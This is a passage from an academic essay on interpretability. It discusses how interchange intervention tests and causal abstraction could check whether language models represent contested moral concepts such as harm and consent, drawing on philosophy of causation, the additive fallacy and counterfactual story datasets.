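Fixing a definition works well for contested concepts, because the experimenter can report that a network computes harm as Beckers and colleagues define it, and readers who prefer another definition will still know what she found. It helps less with vague concepts, because she has to pick a cut-off, such as six facts out of ten, and may have no good reason to prefer six to five. It helps least with tacit competence, where a network that learned about consent from ordinary writing may follow a pattern that nobody has written down. If that network failed the test, the result would show only that it doesn't follow the chosen definition.

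### Testing a family of precisifications

An experimenter can test every reasonable cut-off instead of picking one, and assert only what holds for all of them. This applies supervaluationism to the interchange intervention test. The numbers below are invented to show how the method would work.

Suppose everyone agrees that a patient who understood three facts or fewer is uninformed and that one who understood seven or more is informed. If t is the smallest number that counts as informed, the reasonable cut-offs are 4, 5, 6 and 7. The base stories are all about competent patients under no pressure. The source stories cover every number of facts from 0 to 10 equally often, and the experimenter copies I. Her label is "valid" if the source patient understood at least t facts. Now suppose the network computes V = C ∧ I ∧ U with a cut-off of 5, and that she has found where it stores I:

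| Cut-off for the labels | Sources that give a wrong answer | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| t = 4 | 4 facts | 10/11 (91%) |
| t = 5 | none | 11/11 (100%) |
| t = 6 | 5 facts | 10/11 (91%) |
| t = 7 | 5 or 6 facts | 9/11 (82%) |
| only sources on which all four cut-offs agree | none | 8/8 (100%) |

She can say that IIA is at least 82% wherever the line falls, and that it is perfect on the clear cases. She can also see that the network's cut-off is 5, but she can't say that 5 is correct. The perfect score is easier to get than the others because it leaves out the difficult stories. A network that looked only for phrases such as "explained everything" might also get the clear cases right.

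Collins objects that supervaluationism can't accommodate higher-order vagueness, which is the lack of a sharp line between the borderline cases and the clear ones. The objection applies here too, because if 4 is a reasonable cut-off, it is hard to say why 3 isn't. A practical reply is to widen the family of cut-offs and check which claims still hold. With cut-offs from 3 to 8, the lowest IIA falls to 8/11, or 73%, but the network is still right about every source on which the cut-offs agree. The experimenter should therefore report the range of cut-offs along with the lowest score.

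She could run the same calculation with rival conceptions instead of cut-offs, but the result would mean less. If she kept only the pairs on which the but-for and actual-causation models of the refugee camp agree, she would throw away the cases that could tell them apart. Agreement between conceptions also establishes less than agreement between cut-offs. According to supervaluationism, a statement that holds on every precisification is true, whereas two sides in a moral dispute may agree about a case and both be wrong.

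### Graded targets

If three out of five annotators say that a story involves harm, the experimenter can set the target to 0.6 instead of rounding it up to "harm". She can't use IIA, because no single answer matches 0.6. She can compare the target with p, the probability that the network gives to "harm" after the swap, for example by calculating the cross-entropy

$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest when p is 0.6, so it penalizes a network that is certain of either answer.

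A family of precisifications can also supply graded values. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a threshold for "tall" that varies according to a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 175 cm then counts as tall with probability 0.16, and a man of 185 cm with probability 0.84. Similarly, if the four cut-offs for being informed are equally likely, a patient who understood five facts gets a value of 0.5, because she meets two of the four.

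Vote shares from annotators are harder to interpret. With five annotators, a share of 0.6 might mean that all five were unsure, or that three were certain of one answer and two of the other. Shared uncertainty suggests that the concept is vague, while confident disagreement suggests that it is contested, so the experimenter should also ask the annotators how confident they are. A share based on five votes is also imprecise. If 60% of all readers would say "harm", the share among five random readers has a standard error of about 0.22, compared with about 0.05 among 100.

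A further problem is that when a swap combines two stories, the vote shares for each story don't determine the target. Suppose three of the five annotators think the source patient was informed, and three think the base patient was uncoerced. If these are the same three people, the share who would accept both is 3/5. If they overlap as little as possible, it is 1/5. But if the same five people read both stories, the experimenter can apply V = C ∧ I ∧ U to each person's values and average the five labels, so she doesn't have to choose between taking the minimum of the vote shares and multiplying them.

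### Combining partial models

People may use different rules for different kinds of story, and so may a network. A single IIA score doesn't show this. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a high-level model is mostly right if 70% of swaps succeed, or whether it could still be completely misleading about how the network works.

When a causal model succeeded only partly, Geiger and colleagues (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which it held perfectly. They took 1,000 examples from a language task, linked two examples if swaps in both directions succeeded, and searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid because a single failed swap breaks up a group. They also want to describe the inputs outside the group.

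Their solution is a combined causal model, which assigns each input to one of several simpler models. For the adder, a combined model might compute x + y first when x is at most 3, compute y + z first when x is between 4 and 6, and add all three numbers at once when x is larger. The last option is the trivial full-sum model, and assigning every input to it would give a perfect IIA without explaining how the network computes the sum. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both a combined model's *faithfulness*, which is its IIA, and its *strength*, which is the share of inputs it does not assign to the trivial model.

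To build one, they run the swaps between every pair of inputs for each simpler model and choose a minimum IIA. For each model, they collect inputs, starting with those whose swaps succeed most often, and stop before the IIA within the collection falls below the minimum. They assign the largest collection to its model and repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

The experiments tested GPT-2 small on adding three numbers and on Boolean logic with 64 possible inputs, such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y). A network could evaluate this expression by starting with the part in parentheses, or it could first rewrite it as X ∨ ¬Y. When every swap had to succeed, the individual models in one comparison covered at most half of the logic inputs, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, every individual model covered all the inputs, so an IIA of 80% couldn't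 distinguish models based on different ways of solving the problem.

Combined models seem well suited to harm. In Richens and colleagues' examples, people judge the robbery by direct harm and the painless shooting by total harm, so a network might do the same. But the procedure finds a list of inputs for each model, and the lists are a complete description only if they cover every possible input. They can do this for the adder, which has 1,000 possible inputs, but not for harm, because the number of possible stories is unlimited. The experimenter would need a rule for choosing which model to apply to a new story, such as "use total harm if the act was meant to spare the victim something worse", and she would have to test it on stories she had not used to find it.

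The scores also cover only swaps between inputs that belong to the same model. If half the stories follow the direct-harm model and half follow the total-harm model, about half of all possible swaps are between the two groups, and the combined score does not measure them.

### Programmable Semantic Interventions

In all these procedures, people supply the labels. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) takes the labels from the network instead. Because IIA doesn't depend on the high-level model's internals, the experimenter can write a *semantic program* instead of an algorithm. The program consists of a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them.

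The list, called the *outcome library*, contains one answer for each value of the variable. In one of their examples, the variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The prompt states that coconuts are brown, asks what colour they are, and lists four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The library is (X, C, P, A). A researcher can write it down without knowing the correct answer or how the network finds that answer.

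The method then measures how the network divides its probability among these answers. If p(oᵢ | x) is the probability of the i-th answer on prompt x, the network's *reading* is

$$q_i(x)=\frac{p(o_i\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_j p(o_j\mid x)$$

Suppose the network gives C a probability of 0.70 and each other label 0.05. Z is then 0.85, so the library covers most of the network's output probability. The reading is about (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06).

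The *transport rule* takes the readings on the base and the source and gives the reading that the base should have after the swap. The simplest rule gives the base the source's reading. If the source is a question with options labelled K, B, Q and D and the network favours the fourth, the swap should make it favour the fourth option in the coconut question, which is labelled A. The rule works even though the two prompts share no labels, because both libraries are ordered by position.

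Some variables matter only in certain prompts. A network's belief about a city's continent should affect its answer to a question about the continent, but not its answer to one about the language. For these cases, Muratore and Mathis add a switch γ, which is 1 if the base prompt asks about the variable and 0 otherwise:

$$\tau=\gamma\,q(s)+(1-\gamma)\,q(b)$$

Here τ is the target, and q(s) and q(b) are the readings on the source and base prompts. Training works much as in distributed alignment search (DAS), except that the method pairs prompts at random and uses τ as the target instead of a counterfactual label.

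### Results with and without correct answers

Muratore and Mathis tested the method on tasks from MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. They compared its best layer with the published results for DAS on colour questions, school science questions and addition, in 12 combinations of network and variable. It matched or beat DAS in 10 and was about a point behind in the other two. This comparison favours the new method, which had more training data and updates. With equal training budgets, DAS reached 91.7% on the position of the correct option in Gemma-2 2B, and three versions of the new method reached 89.0% to 92.0%.

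They also tested how much choosing the pairs carefully matters. When the targets came from the network's own readings, shuffling which source went with which base lowered IIA by less than 0.1 points. Drawing the sources from a less varied set of prompts lowered it by more than 5 points. This is encouraging for anyone who finds matched stories hard to write, but an option's position is much easier to separate from the rest of a prompt than consent is.

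The most relevant experiment for value-laden concepts used the science questions without their correct answers. Gemma-2 2B answers about 80% of the training questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on each of four kinds of target, one of which did use the correct answers for comparison. They then checked how often a swap between new questions made the network give the answer it had given on the source question:

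| Training target | All 589 pairs | 111 pairs where the source answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the network's full reading | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| its top answer and the probability of that answer | 95.2% | 84.7% |
| its top answer only | 92.9% | 79.3% |
| the correct answer | 92.4% | 72.1% |
| no swap | 25.6% | 30.6% |

The type of target mattered most where the network was wrong. If the network's answer is B and the correct answer is C, copying its state should transfer B, and a subspace trained on C is worse at this. Keeping the network's level of confidence in the targets also helped, which is some evidence that graded targets are worth the extra work. On MIB's own score, which rewards correct answers, the subspace trained on correct answers did slightly better, at 71.5% against 70.0%.

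In another experiment, Muratore and Mathis trained the method to produce a requested reading without any source prompt. It produced the requested option 94.8% of the time for multiple-choice questions and 63.7% of the time for addition, where chance is 50%. The multiple-choice version could also approximate mixed readings, such as an even split between two options. An experimenter might therefore be able to test how a network behaves when a variable is at 0.6 without needing a story that gives it that value.

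The method did worse on questions about cities, where DAS was ahead in all six comparisons. The network's readings were often spread over many entries in the library, and for continents its top entry was correct on only 43.8% of prompts. In the remaining task, completing the sentences about Mary and John, the targets came from the benchmark's high-level model, so the task doesn't test whether the network can supply them. None of the five tasks involves a value-laden concept. Muratore and Mathis say their programs were easy to write, and that for more abstract variables it may be hard to find a library that is clean and still captures most of the network's probability.

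### A semantic program for consent

Suppose the network has to say whether a surgeon wronged a patient, and the experimenter wants to swap consent. The library contains two values, "yes" and "no". She can get the value for the source story by asking the network whether the patient consented. Muratore and Mathis do something similar for the cities, because some of their source sentences mention a city but not its continent or language. The experimenter doesn't have to say what makes consent valid, so she can run the test even if people can apply the concept without being able to define it.

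The experimenter still has to say how consent affects the verdict. This was easy in the multiple-choice task, because the fourth position in one question corresponds to the fourth position in another. But whether a patient consented is a different question from whether the surgeon wronged him, so she can't simply copy the source's answer to the base. She needs a rule such as "without consent, the answer is yes, unless the patient would have died without surgery". People disagree about that exception, so the transport rule now contains the contested judgement.

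She could avoid the problem by making the verdict itself the variable. The base input would then take on the source input's answer to the same question. But this test only finds where the network holds its answer, much like the test using the full-sum model of the adder.

Even with a good transport rule, a high score wouldn't show that the network shares our concept of consent. A network might treat any signature as consent, and so classify a patient who signed under threat as having consented. If the experimenter copies the stored value into another story and the verdict changes as the rule predicts, the network passes. The test has located something that the network uses, but the label "consent" comes from the network's own answers. To find out whether it matches a human concept, the experimenter also has to collect people's judgements of the same source stories and compare them with the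 network's readings. She should keep those judgements out of the training, because a subspace trained on them may be worst at carrying the network's mistakes, such as its answer about the patient who signed under threat.

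## Why a value-laden variable is hard to change on its own

All of these procedures need source stories in which a variable such as harm or consent has a different value from the one in the base. Writing them would be difficult even if everyone agreed on a definition, because nobody can take the harm out of a story and leave everything else as it was. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Two situations that are alike in every descriptive fact contain the same harm.
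2. An author who removes the harm from a story therefore has to change at least one descriptive fact.
3. She can usually do this in several ways, and different ways may lead to different answers.
4. "Set harm to zero" therefore doesn't name a single intervention.

Philosophers express step 1 by saying that harm supervenes on the descriptive facts. Hardly anyone in ethics denies that values supervene in this way. R. M. Hare used the example of St Francis. If St Francis was a good man, then anyone else who behaved exactly as he did in the same circumstances was good too.

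Changing only an evaluative word, such as turning "a harmless joke" into "a harmful joke", does not avoid step 2. A reader who learns that the joke was harmful will assume that it upset someone or made someone lose a job. The edit leaves these facts unstated, and a network may infer different ones than a person would.

To see how step 3 works, take a story in which a nurse misreads a label and gives a patient the wrong drug, which causes a seizure. The table lists three ways to remove the harm. The answers are plausible guesses, not survey results:

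| Edit | Did the nurse do anything wrong? | Does she owe the patient an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| the drug turns out to have no effect on him | yes | yes |
| a colleague stops her before she gives it | yes | probably not |
| she reads the label correctly and gives the right drug | no | no |

The last edit removes the nurse's mistake along with the harm, so an experimenter whose model includes a variable for mistakes would avoid that edit. The other two keep the mistake but differ in whether the patient received the wrong drug, which matters for the second question.

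Steps 1 and 2 are also true of addition. Changing S = x + y requires changing x or y in the adder's input. This causes no problem, because (4, 5), (3, 6) and (2, 7) all make S equal to 9 and have the same effect on the final sum. The argument therefore depends on step 3, which is true of some questions but not others.

### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe the same problem in medicine. Their invented example has two kinds of cholesterol: HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Total cholesterol is defined in terms of the two:

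| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

About 48% of the people in this example have heart disease. Setting someone's total cholesterol to "medium" could lower the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how we do it. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

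They consider four ways to describe the manipulation's effect: give both numbers, assign a probability to each way of reaching "medium", say that we can't tell, or report just one of the numbers. They regard the last as misleading, and point out that a randomized trial would produce it. If the trial drug raised HDL and lowered LDL, the result would be 10%, with no sign that another drug might have given 80%. Similarly, an experimenter who removes harm from every story in the same way gets one result, with no sign that another way of removing it might have given a different one.

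Manipulating total cholesterol sometimes has a determinate effect. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that both routes to "medium" give a heart disease risk of 0.3, which makes the effect on heart disease determinate. The effect on another disease, which depends only on HDL, is still ambiguous. In the nurse's story, the first two edits lead to the same answer about whether she did wrong but different answers about whether she owes an explanation. So the experimenter has to check whether harm is ambiguous for each question separately.

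In the cholesterol example, the two routes would have the same effect only by numerical coincidence, and standard methods for inferring causes from data assume that such coincidences don't occur. In a network, there could be a good reason for different routes to have the same effect. A network that works out whether there was harm, and uses only the result, will respond the same way however the harm is removed. Whether different edits have the same effect therefore depends on the network, and swaps can help to establish it.

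### When one value stands for several

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, discuss the general requirement that total cholesterol violates, which they call the abstract invariance condition. In simplified form, for any two settings v₁ and v₂ of the low-level variables,

$$\tau(v_1)=\tau(v_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\tau\big(f(v_1,u)\big)=\tau\big(f(v_2,u)\big)\quad\text{for every }u$$

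Here τ translates low-level settings into high-level ones, f is the set of low-level equations, and u is the set of all background factors. The condition requires that two low-level settings with the same high-level value also have the same effects after translation. The adder's S meets this condition because only the sum of x and y affects what happens next. Xia and Bareinboim note that people usually assume the condition holds when they simplify a model, although it is hard to verify and often false.

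They propose the *projected abstraction* for cases where the condition fails. In their main example, two companies sell three insurance plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. A customer's claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and 0.1 under plan 2. An analyst who records only "cheap" or "expensive" can't say how giving someone a cheap plan would affect their claim.

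Xia and Bareinboim's solution is to treat "set the plan to cheap" as a random choice between plans 1 and 2, in the proportions each company sells them. Plan 1 makes up 80% of the first company's cheap plans, so the probability of a successful claim is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company sells the two plans in the reverse proportions, so its probability is 0.26.

This means the simplified causal model needs an extra arrow from company to claim. In the detailed model, the company affects the claim only through the plan. In the simplified model, the company still affects the claim after we set the plan to "cheap", because it affects which cheap plan the customer is likely to have. In an experiment with coloured images of digits, Xia and Bareinboim reduced each image to "light" or "dark". A model without the extra arrow failed to learn the right answer, while a model with it became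 more accurate as it received more data.

The same reasoning applies to consent. Suppose the high-level model predicts how severely to punish a wrongdoer, and it uses the single value "no valid consent" whether consent was obtained by lies or by threats. If the hospital stories mostly involve lies and the police stories mostly involve threats, the setting will affect the predicted punishment even after the experimenter has set consent to "invalid". The model then needs an arrow from setting to punishment, even though being in a hospital is not itself a reason for leniency.

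A projected abstraction makes the intervention well defined, but only relative to a set of proportions, and Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that others are possible. If we gave plans 1 and 2 equal weight at both companies, the probability of a successful claim would be 0.5 at each, and the extra arrow would disappear. Two experimenters who take the proportions from their own stories, whether handwritten or generated by a language model, will get different labels if their mixes differ. Experimenters should therefore report how often each way of removing consent occurs in their stories, and give a separate score for each way.

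### Can anyone intervene on harm at all?

In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Baumgartner makes a more radical objection, aimed at James Woodward's 2003 theory of causation. On that theory, X causes Y only if an intervention on X could change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X and be statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by another route.

Baumgartner's example is a mental state that supervenes on a brain state, but his argument works equally well for harm. Let H be the harm in a story, F the descriptive facts on which it supervenes, and A a reader's answer:

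1. An intervention on H must be independent of any cause of A that acts by a route avoiding H.
2. F causes A by such a route, because F fixes H without causing it.
3. Every change in H comes with a change in F.
4. So no intervention on H is possible, and H does not cause A.

Baumgartner thinks the argument that mental states have no effects is valid but its conclusion is false, so one of its premises must be false. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had already rejected the requirement to hold the underlying facts fixed. They argue that to find out whether a mental state causes an action, we should hold fixed the common causes of both, but not the brain state that realizes the mental state. Comparing cases with the same brain state but without the mental state is impossible and, in their view, also irrelevant.

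Woodward's position has shifted. In a 2008 passage quoted by Baumgartner, he says that a causal claim is "illegitimate or ill-defined" if the interventions it requires are impossible. Baumgartner replies that a theory with this restriction doesn't cover supervening variables, so it can't support the view that mental states have effects. Woodward's *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) instead contends that arguments like Baumgartner's are mistaken about what to hold fixed. His *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes the lower-level facts that realize it, in a way that fits the higher-level change. Those facts are not a confounder, a separate cause that could distort the result. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) calls interventions that affect a whole and its parts together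 "fat-handed".

Woodward's later view matches how we treat other higher-level variables. We heat a gas by making its molecules move faster, and nobody thinks we should hold their motion fixed while we do it. But the view allows any change in the facts that fits the change in harm, and all three edits to the nurse's story fit. It therefore answers Baumgartner's objection but leaves the ambiguity that Spirtes and Scheines describe. This ambiguity rarely matters for a gas, because different arrangements of molecules at the same temperature have nearly the same effect on a thermometer, but we don't know that different facts involving the same harm have nearly the same effect on a network.

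An experimenter working inside a network has more freedom than someone writing a prompt. The words of the prompt cause the activations at a later location L, so she can overwrite L without changing the words. Baumgartner's argument doesn't rule this out, because the link between the prompt and L is an ordinary causal one. Supervenience holds only between the activations at L and the value of H that the alignment map assigns to them. Many patterns of activation may count as "no harm", and copying one of them into L changes H and its realizer together, as Woodward recommends.

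The network can then store "no harm" while the prompt describes a seizure, much as the adder can store 9 as the sum of 1 and 2. Arithmetic supplies the label for the adder, and the high-level model supplies one for harm because its equations allow H to be 0 whatever the facts are. This resembles Alexander Reutlinger's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* discusses, that we set a variable by a kind of miracle without asking whether an intervention could have done it.

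However, the story the label describes does not exist, so nobody can check the label by asking people about it. The experimenter can only ask about possible stories, such as the one where the drug has no effect or the one where a colleague steps in. If people's answers differ between these stories, she has to decide which one the label should follow.

### Killing, letting die and the additive fallacy

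Moral philosophers have long used pairs of cases that differ in one respect. In James Rachels's best-known pair, from 1975, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath. Another man sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and watches him die. As Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Rachels thought neither man was worse. He concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, so it can't make active euthanasia worse than passive. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels (1979) defends this general claim as the Equivalence Thesis and admits that it is radical.

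Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses a similar pair. Alfred poisons his wife's coffee, while Bert, who also wants his wife dead, lets her die after she poisons her own. Thomson shows how easily we can go wrong when we draw a general conclusion from such a pair. Suppose one murderer cuts off a man's head and another punches a man on the nose, knowing that the victim's unusual medical condition will make the punch fatal. The two murders are equally bad, but it doesn't follow that cutting off heads is in general no worse than punching noses.

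Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, identifies the assumption behind these arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan thinks Rachels relies on the principle that a morally relevant factor must make a difference in every pair of cases where it alone varies. This principle assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. Kagan asks why the factors should be added rather than, say, multiplied. He also points out that someone could produce a rival pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If one pair could settle the matter, the two pairs would prove contradictory conclusions.

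A causal model can accommodate Kagan's point with an interaction term, which lets the effect of one variable depend on the value of another. Suppose a driver is taking five injured people to hospital. In one version he passes a dying stranger without stopping, and in the other he runs over a stranger who is blocking the road. Many people think the second is much worse. Let K be 1 for killing and 0 for letting die, and let M be 1 if the agent wants the victim dead. With invented numbers, one equation for how wrong the act is would be

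W = 6K + 10M − 6KM

| | Letting die: K = 0 | Killing: K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The driver: M = 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Rachels's cousins: M = 1 | 10 | 10 |

Killing adds 6 in the driver's case, but the last term cancels that 6 in Rachels's case, so his judgement about the cousins can be correct even though killing matters elsewhere. An experimenter has to test K at each value of M, because if she swapped K only in stories about murderous cousins, she might wrongly conclude that K never affects the network's output.

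The interaction term also makes the model easier to fit. An equation with a constant, K, M and KM can match any four numbers, so matching these four is no evidence for it. As with the default utility, the experimenter has to fix the equation before running the swaps.

In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling proves that additive models can't represent some simple cases. In the model he examines, each factor is 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. We multiply each factor by a weight, add the results, and ought to act if the total is at least zero. Now imagine a bomb with switches in London and Chicago that explodes only if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are up, and a villain in each city plans to flip the switch there. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. The total must therefore be negative if both succeed (w₁ + w₂ < 0) and if neither does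 (−w₁ − w₂ < 0). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no weights can represent this case.

Keeling notes that supporters of additivity can reply that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and that the villains' movements matter only because they affect this. A modeller would make the same repair by adding a variable for the explosion. Wolfgang Schwarz similarly suggests that if wanting to be rich and wanting to be famous don't add up, we may also want not to be both. Brown shows that such repairs are nearly always available, because a careful definition of additivity places almost no restriction on how we value complete situations. The dispute is therefore more about which features we count separately than about whether values add up.

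### What is left of holism

Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons goes further than Kagan's objection. It holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against the act, in another. In one of his examples, I have borrowed a book from you, which is normally a reason to return it to you. If I find out that you stole the book from the library, the fact that I borrowed it from you is no longer a reason to return it to you.

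Interaction terms can handle this too. Brown discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. Let G be 1 for virtue and 0 for vice, and let H here be 1 for happiness and 0 for unhappiness. The equation

value = H(2G − 1)

gives happiness a value of 1 in a virtuous person and −1 in a vicious one. A feature that changes sides is no obstacle to a causal model, provided that the model includes whatever makes it change.

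Dancy doubts that anyone can complete the list of such conditions. The theft from the library cancels my reason to return the book to you, but that reason might be restored if you are about to take the book back to the library yourself. An equation with a term for every combination of ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 terms, and one for twenty features has over a million. Such an equation would be little more than a list of verdicts, and it wouldn't help with a story in which a twenty-first feature mattered.

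Holism alone doesn't show that the list of conditions is endless, since a short rule might determine when a feature counts for or against something, as with happiness in the Kantian view. The experimenter can also reduce the problem by restricting her claim to a narrow range of stories, such as those about adult patients and planned operations, and checking for conditions she has missed. If a swap usually has one effect but occasionally has the opposite, she should read the exceptions before treating them as noise.

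Her scores also would not reflect Dancy's distinction between reasons and *enablers*, which are conditions that allow something else to be a reason. My promise to help you is a reason to help, but the fact that nobody forced me to make it is only an enabler. V = C ∧ I ∧ U treats the absence of coercion like every other condition. Two models that differed only in which conditions were enablers would give the same labels, so no IIA could distinguish them.

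### Race, sex and what a change of name changes

A similar dispute concerns race and sex. Discrimination researchers often send employers CVs that differ only in whether the name suggests a Black or a white applicant. They want to know whether an employer would have treated the same person differently if that person had been of another race.

Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticizes this idea in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). Researchers can get round the difficulty of manipulating race by changing names in experiments, but she argues that this reduces race to its outward signs. In her view, race is a social category made up partly of the relations and meanings that give those signs their importance. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a related argument in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). Causal models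 of fairness often treat sex as a cause of a person's other features. If some of those features are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society, they are not separate effects, and we can't change sex while holding them fixed.

Suppose a CV mentions a year away from work to look after a baby. If we change only the name, from Emily to Greg, we may also change how an employer reads that year, because it may seem routine for Emily but unusual for Greg. The two CVs can then differ in more than the applicant's apparent gender.

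The objection is the same as for harm, that a variable and what constitutes it are not separate causes. But an author can change the facts that make the nurse's mistake harmful, because they are in the story. The social practices that give the year at home its meaning are outside the CV, so editing it can't change them. The premise is also more controversial than it was for harm. Nearly everyone accepts that harm supervenes on descriptive facts, but people who think of sex as a biological trait will deny that social practices are part of what sex is.

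Defenders of the CV experiments can reply that the experiments measure the effect of the employer's beliefs about the applicant, which a different name does change. An experimenter can likewise change a network's stored judgement of harm while the facts stay fixed, even though the harm itself can't change. But she has to be careful about what she claims to have changed. If she learns a direction in the activations from pairs of names, it may carry only the signal of a person's sex. A small effect from swapping it would not rule out an effect from the network's other associations with women.

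### Changing the parts and letting the value follow

The experimenter might avoid the problem by never intervening on the value-laden variable. She could instead change whether the patient was informed or coerced, and use the three-condition model to compute whether the consent was valid. Making the consent invalid could mean adding a lie, a threat or a sedative, whereas setting U (uncoerced) to 0 leaves only the threat.

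This is an improvement because each swap now has its own prediction, and readers who reject the textbook model can replace its equation and reuse the same stories. But some ambiguity remains, because coercion can take the form of a gun, blackmail or a pharmacist's demand for a bribe, and setting U itself requires a moral judgement. The experimenter can divide U into variables such as "the pharmacist asked for money" until they are all descriptive. But she may then have dozens of variables, and her model will describe how the network responds to details of stories but won't show whether it has anything like a concept of consent.

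Changing only the parts also doesn't test the most interesting hypothesis, which is that the network computes V, the validity of consent, and bases its verdict on it. In the adder, changing x and y shows that both affect the answer, but a network that added y and z first would pass the same test. To show that the network computes x + y, the experimenter has to copy x + y. Similarly, she has to copy V to test the hypothesis about consent.

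Consent can be invalid for different reasons, and an experimenter can use this to test whether a network has a variable V for whether consent was valid. In the base story, the patient gave valid consent, and the question is whether the surgeon should lose his licence. The experimenter picks the location where she expects V to be and replaces its activations with those from a story about a deceived patient, then separately with those from a story about a coerced one. If the location holds V and nothing else that affects the verdict, both swaps should change the answer equally. If they don't, the network may have no such variable, or it may store how consent failed alongside V.

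DAS can help separate these possibilities. The experimenter trains the subspace using only sources with coerced patients, then tests it on sources with deceived ones. If it still works, the network probably represents something the two kinds of story share. That might be invalid consent or just bad behavior by the surgeon, so the experimenter also needs sources in which a surgeon with valid consent does something else wrong, such as operating while drunk. Woodward holds that the right level for a causal variable is always an empirical matter. If the subspace fails on deceived patients, or also works on drunk surgeons, the experimenter has no good evidence for V and should let the parts affect the verdict directly.

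## Writing and checking pairs of stories

To test a network for a variable like valid consent, an experimenter needs dozens of stories about deceived patients, coerced patients and drunk surgeons, and she has to know the value of every variable in each. Writing the stories in pairs makes this easier. She takes one story, changes one thing and keeps both versions. If the edit worked, she knows that only one value changed, even if she couldn't list the others.

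### Stories written by hand

Psychologists and philosophers usually write their own stories, as Sommers and Rachels did. A careful writer can control what changes between stories, but can write only a limited number, and often nobody else checks them. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses 100 scenarios written by the experimenter, including ten dilemmas that each appear in two wordings meant to be equivalent. No independent panel reviewed the scenarios. The paper acknowledges this and notes that its analysis needs no correct answers. But if a model answers the two wordings differently, we can't attribute the difference to a flaw in the model until we know that the wordings are equivalent.

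A writer can also start from existing dilemmas and discard the messy ones. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) keeps only dilemmas in which an action breaks exactly one rule from a list by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "Do not deceive", so that a second rule can't affect the answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) applies a similar filter to 680 dilemmas from the same source and keeps the 544 for which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two available actions broke the rule at stake. This filter checked only one yes-or-no variable, whether an action broke the rule, and still removed a fifth of the dilemmas.

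### Restaurant reviews

In *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 existing restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit (the food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. This brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers then labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or not mentioned, and gave the whole review a star rating.

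The paper illustrates this with an invented four-star review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. If the review instead calls the lobster terrible, the rating falls to two stars, but if it doesn't mention the lobster, the rating falls only to three. A writer can change a consent story in the same two ways. A story in which the patient refuses is different from one that never mentions consent, because readers of the second will probably assume that the hospital obtained a signature.

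The labels may be more useful than the edits for an interchange intervention test, because any two texts with known values can serve as base and source. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) took 19,684 training pairs from the human edits and 74,574 from matching reviews on their labels.

Few datasets have been built with this much care. *MCCE* (2024) describes CEBaB as the only dataset its authors knew of with human-verified edits of this kind. Reviews are also an easy subject. Their aspects can vary independently, since a restaurant with good lobster can have a rude waiter, and readers can tell that the waiter was rude without a theory of service.

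### OffTheRails: a causal graph turned into stories

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, tried to combine the control of handwritten stories with the scale of automatic ones. They started from a causal graph of a dilemma in which an action leads to something good and something harmful. Three features of the graph can vary:

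- The harm is a means (action → harm → good) or a side effect (harm ← action → good).
- The harm is evitable, or it is inevitable because an outside cause would have produced it anyway.
- The main character causes the harm by acting, or fails to prevent someone else from causing it.

The OffTheRails benchmark has 400 stories, made from 50 scenarios with eight versions each. The researchers had GPT-4 fill in the characters, actions and outcomes, then joined the pieces into stories.

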